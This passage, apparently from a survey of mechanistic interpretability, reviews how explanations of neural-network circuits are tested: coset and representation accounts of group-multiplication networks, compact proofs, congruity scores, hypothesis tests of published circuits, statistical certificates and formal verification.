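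In 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six objects, more than 99% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and in most cases hardly varied there at all. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. Using absolute values instead of ReLUs, which lets one neuron do the job of two, lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues argue that the representation account does not predict this improvement.

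Researchers couldn't use the logits to choose between the two accounts, because both predict similar scores. Stander and colleagues show that counting the cosets that ab and c share gives scores that correlate with the traces. Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence therefore fits the coset account too.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A complete explanation of a network should tell us how accurate the network is without our having to run every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this idea into a test. A researcher uses the explanation to write a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program must be sound, meaning that its guarantee can never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. Two quantities then grade the explanation:

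tightness = guaranteed accuracy / true accuracy

proof length ≈ the number of arithmetic operations the program performs

Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, a tightness of 1, but the proof is very long and explains nothing. Guaranteeing at least 0% accuracy takes no work, but the guarantee is useless, or "vacuous". A good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability research, notes that judging explanations this way directly rewards accuracy and simplicity.

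Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more attention than the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
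| Check only simpler sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two terms | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a crude error estimate | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. It relies on attention computing a weighted average, which means that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them.

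The guarantees weaken further down because the proof has to allow for the largest possible error from whatever the explanation leaves out. The path that bypasses attention has almost no effect on the real network, yet a crude estimate of its error made the guarantee vacuous. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. A weak guarantee can therefore come from a poor explanation or a poor proof.

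### What the bounds said about the group networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such guarantees to compare accounts of how networks perform group multiplication. They argued that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. The coset account requires certain sums to be zero for the right products, but it puts few constraints on the size of the other sums and omits the network's bias terms. The representation account doesn't explain how ReLUs multiply matrices.

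Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two explanations. In the standard representation, the matrices act on four-dimensional space. They found that the network had learned five evenly spaced vectors in this space, and that each rearrangement's matrix moves these vectors the same way the rearrangement moves the five objects. They call such a set of vectors a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the representation. Each neuron handles one of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. A neuron's inputs depend on where a rearrangement sends a vector, so they are constant on cosets. They also come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

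This explained a puzzling result from the earlier work, where networks learned another four-dimensional representation of S5 much less often than the standard one. The smallest set for the less common representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

To get a guarantee, the program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Because this network is symmetric, checking it on one input is enough to check all 14,400. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the right answer's logit leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the differences between the real logits are off by at most 4, the real network must be right too. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

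Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the guarantees.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. In many of the networks where it was 0%, Wu and colleagues found a specific departure from their ρ-set account. Some used different directions in neurons that should have shared one, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so finding those properties in a network does not show that the ρ-set account describes it correctly.

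The coset account's 0% guarantee is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The guarantee doesn't support the account, but it doesn't show that the account's observations about neurons are false either.

Interventions have nearly the opposite weakness, because an explanation can pass them and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions was therefore weak support for the coset account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it. A tight guarantee from a short proof is much stronger support. It favours the ρ-set account for about half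 the networks and leaves the rest unexplained.

The ReLUs in the modular-addition networks may have a similar explanation. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others showed in 2024 that these ReLUs in effect approximate an integral by summing many terms, and used this to bound the networks' errors with little computation. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of their own unexplained networks also approximate integrals this way.

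### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether two networks work the same way. If they do, an explanation of the smaller one could also apply to the larger. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a test for this that does not require stating the algorithm.

They first make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then ask whether the activations of one network are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. (Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.) If the two networks share an algorithm, each should come out closer about half the time. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s the number of times that a network's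 own variant is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the network's own variant is closer in 12 of 20 comparisons, s/n is 1.2 and the congruity is 0.8. If it is always closer, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers they had programmed by hand in RASP, much as Tracr compiles programs into weights. Each transformer decided whether a list of ten numbers included every number from 1 to 10. Four of the six programs sorted the numbers, and two counted them. Congruity was high between networks that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

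Sun and Toneva then measured congruity among GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect-object task. Earlier circuit studies had found circuits that were consistent within each family but differed between the two. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

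The result agrees with the circuit studies, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The Clock and the Pizza would be a harder test, because both algorithms place numbers on circles and differ only in their later steps. Researchers must also find a circuit in each network before the method can make the variants, though they don't have to interpret it.

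### What stands in the way of larger models

Compact proofs need a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for choosing the best continuation of a paragraph. The disputes over small networks also depended on mathematics that is rarely available elsewhere. Stander and colleagues could search all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that best matched each neuron, but nobody has a comparable list of the concepts a language model might use.

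Worst-case error estimates also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became vacuous. This happened in a single attention layer without an MLP or layer norm, whereas a language model has dozens of layers with both. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't accumulate, in which case a better account of the algorithm would not solve the problem.

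They suggest accepting guarantees about typical rather than worst-case behaviour. Statistical certificates, described in the next section, also lack certainty, but they can be applied to networks too large for a proof.

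## How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

Gross and colleagues' compact proofs give certainty, but so far only for very small networks. For larger networks, researchers usually run interventions on a sample of inputs and need to know how much chance could have affected the result. Any guarantee they give covers only one stated quantity, such as the average effect of one kind of swap on a particular population of prompts.

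### Testing published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three properties that circuits are commonly expected to have. In each test, they reject a null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the full network on 40% to 60% of inputs |
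| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and treat the new edges as irrelevant.

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A circuit therefore passes when the researchers don't find significant evidence against it, which may simply mean they have too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test.

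| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Built from the program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | Four layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

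The documentation circuit's minimality is marked unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but in an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The induction circuit's pass on independence is weaker evidence than it looks, because its dataset had only 40 sequences.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the network but ignores by how much, so even a circuit that was very slightly worse on every input would fail. The indirect-object circuit did better than the network on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits found in trained networks did so on 10% or fewer.

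These four circuits are still far from arbitrary. The two in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole network. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

### Watching the score while it comes in

Researchers often check a score as an experiment runs and stop when it looks good. This makes a lucky result more likely, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the score.

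The tighter version works like a bet. Suppose someone wants to show that patching a circuit restores more than 90% of the logit difference on average, with each score limited to between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each intervention, bets that the score will be above 0.9:

new money = old money × (1 + λ · (score − 0.9))

Here λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is 0.9 or less, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 and claim that the average is above 0.9, with at most a 5% risk of error. If every score were 1 and λ were always 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows, the money would grow by 5% with each intervention and pass 20 after 62 interventions.

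On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 heads needed 102 prompts to establish 90% recovery and 357 to establish 95%. A circuit of three heads needed 110 and 840. A guarantee of 90% therefore doesn't show which circuit is the better account.

The result also depends on the kind of swap. Asiaee compressed a digit-recognition network by merging the 512 units of one layer into 256. The compressed and original networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are valid for the same compressed network, so a certificate has to specify which swaps it covers. Asiaee also stresses that a reliable estimate of a score does not show that the score captures the right causal structure.

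### Proofs over a region of inputs

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs can miss the ones on which it goes wrong. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this with a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region can produce a forbidden output. They worked with image classifiers, where a region can include every image that differs only slightly from a chosen one.

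Their input guarantee requires that, for every image z in the region,

distance between circuit(z) and network(z) ≤ δ

where δ is a fixed tolerance and everything outside the circuit has a constant activation, such as zero. Verifiers normally check one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input, and have the verifier check the difference between the two outputs.

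The patching guarantee addresses the arbitrary choice of replacement activations. The circuit receives a fixed image, and its output must stay close to the network's whichever image in the region supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two input bits, x1 and x2. Its six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR, and since repeated values cancel, the output is x2. A search that removes one component at a time discards the last one and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Yet the first component alone gives the right answer.

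They prove that a one-at-a-time search avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Requiring both the input and patching guarantees ensures that this condition holds, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of permitted activations is also permitted. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist, and finding the smallest one requires a slower search.

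The table compares circuits checked only on sampled inputs with circuits that have the input guarantee. Sizes are in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled and guaranteed | Average time, sampled and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
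| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

The guaranteed circuits held in every case, as they had to, because the search removes a component only if the circuit passes verification without it. The sampled circuits' failure rate is more informative, since the guaranteed circuits were only slightly larger. In the patching experiments, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages held over the region. The guaranteed circuits were about the same size but took up to 90 minutes each.

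Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The architectures they used came from earlier verification research, including an annual competition for verifiers. Regions of this kind also suit images better than text, because most small changes to a token's vector don't correspond to any real token.

### The least a claim can cost

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many interventions a claim about mechanism needs, whatever statistical method the researcher uses. The paper is a November 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs or repeat its experiments.

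Suppose the claim is that swapping certain units makes a network give the predicted answer more than 90% of the time, and that the true rate is 94%. The claim would be false in a network where the rate was 90% or lower. Of these, a network with a rate of exactly 90% would be the hardest to distinguish from the real one. The information distance D* measures how much evidence an average intervention gives against this closest rival. For a success rate p and a threshold τ,

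D* = p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

With p = 0.94 and τ = 0.9, this is 0.041 − 0.031, or about 0.01 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

The general definition covers experiments with several kinds of intervention:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(a; θ, θ′)

Here θ is the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ is any rival mechanism that would make the claim false. The share of interventions of kind a is w(a). KL(a; θ, θ′) is the average logarithm of how much more probable the results of such an intervention are under θ than under θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per intervention against the closest rival when the researcher chooses the shares w(a) that maximize it.

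He and colleagues prove that any method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D* interventions

The proof compares how often the method confirms the claim in the real network and in a rival network where the claim is false. With α = 0.05, the method must always confirm the claim in the real network and do so at most 5% of the time in the rival. To separate the two this sharply, its results must supply at least ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, of evidence on average. With D* = 0.01, each intervention supplies about 0.01 nats, so the method needs at least 3.0/0.01, or about 300, interventions.

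If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. This happens when a false mechanism would give exactly the same results in every permitted experiment. For example, a researcher who looks only at outputs cannot certify that a network computes parity with the two-state machine rather than by counting.

When the gap Δ between the true rate and the threshold is small, D* is roughly Δ² / (2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the evidence needed. The table gives the amounts of evidence needed for the claim that, in one recurrent network, some set of at most three hidden units reaches a 90% success rate.

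| Gap above the threshold | Lower bound | Median cost, averaging the evidence | Median cost, multiplying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 | 5,840 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 | 33,600 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 | 165,000 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 | 769,000 |

The last two columns differ because there were 42 candidate sets. The claim is true if any one of them succeeds, so He and colleagues average the evidence across candidates, and strong evidence for one is enough. If the evidence is multiplied instead, the researcher has to gather information about every candidate. The lower bound can be reached only as α becomes very small, which is partly why even the better method needs about four times the lower bound here.

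Judging the claim directly from a sample takes less work but is unreliable, because the candidate that scores best is often a lucky one. In tests on GPT-2 models, He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so the claim was false. The simple method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method never accepted such a claim in 3,600 trials.

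### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track the parity of six-bit sequences, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. To find which units carry the parity, they ran a network on two different three-bit openings, copied the values of some units from one run into the other, and continued with three more bits. A swap succeeded if the final answer was correct for the copied opening followed by those three bits.

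They calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of openings and endings. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Half the pairs of openings have the same parity, so swapping no units would succeed half the time. A set could therefore reach 90% while succeeding on only 80% of the swaps that should change the answer.

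They then studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, trained with one recipe but different random seeds. They swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last token between prompts that differed only in which of two names was repeated. A swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs.

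| Model | Accuracy | Success rate of best pair of heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Median interventions to certify the 90% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
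| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

Only the comparison among the five seeds isolates the effect of the random start, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately. The 95% threshold also makes the seeds look more different than they are. Some need two heads to reach it and others need three, but their best pairs all succeed between 90% and 98% of the time. Each of these pairs has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. In one of these models, the number of heads needed for 95% went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

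These circuits also explain only part of the task. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for GPT-2 small includes the heads that work out the answer, whereas He and colleagues count only the last-token heads whose outputs are enough to switch that answer.

### Auditing larger models

He and colleagues next tested seven language models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the indirect-object task, naming a country's capital, and multiple choice. They searched each model for small sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. Before the main test, they recorded claims such as "at most three heads are enough for 90%", along with the expected number of interventions. They tested the claims on newly drawn prompts.

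They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, above the 80% that the ranges were meant to capture. The 5% error limit applied to each claim separately, so some of the 220 could be false. However, every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

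The researchers picked claims that the pilot study suggested were true, and tested only those they expected to be practical to test, so the high success rate doesn't mean that most published circuit claims would pass. The result mainly shows that a pilot can predict how much testing a certificate will need, and that the method works on models of this size.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took roughly 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact number of heads needed for 90%. Naming capitals took two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions.

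### Why a certified circuit is not yet a program

A certificate of this kind shows that a few components carry enough information to change the answer at a stated rate, but not what that information is. In the parity networks, units that stored Even or Odd would pass, but so would units that stored the number of 1s, because copying the count also copies its parity. The certificate therefore can't show that a network runs the two-state machine.

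The indirect-object test can't identify a pointer either. Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other prompt repeats Mary instead. After the swap, the model should answer "John". Heads would produce this answer whether they carried the word "John" or a reference to the second name. A researcher could distinguish the two with swaps like those of Prakash and colleagues, and certify how often the model gives the answer that only a reference would produce.

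Certifying a whole state machine would take many such claims. Each transition would need its own test, and showing that no other pathway contributes would take more evidence, because it requires ruling out alternatives. The guarantee would also cover only inputs like those the researchers sampled, which for the parity networks were sequences of six bits.

He and colleagues note that their method also works when the candidate is a learned subspace rather than a set of heads. But it would then certify misleading alignment maps, such as those Sutter, Minder and colleagues found for untrained language models, as readily as sound ones. For a map that passes every swap, D* at a threshold of 90% is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, so the lower bound is only 29 swaps.
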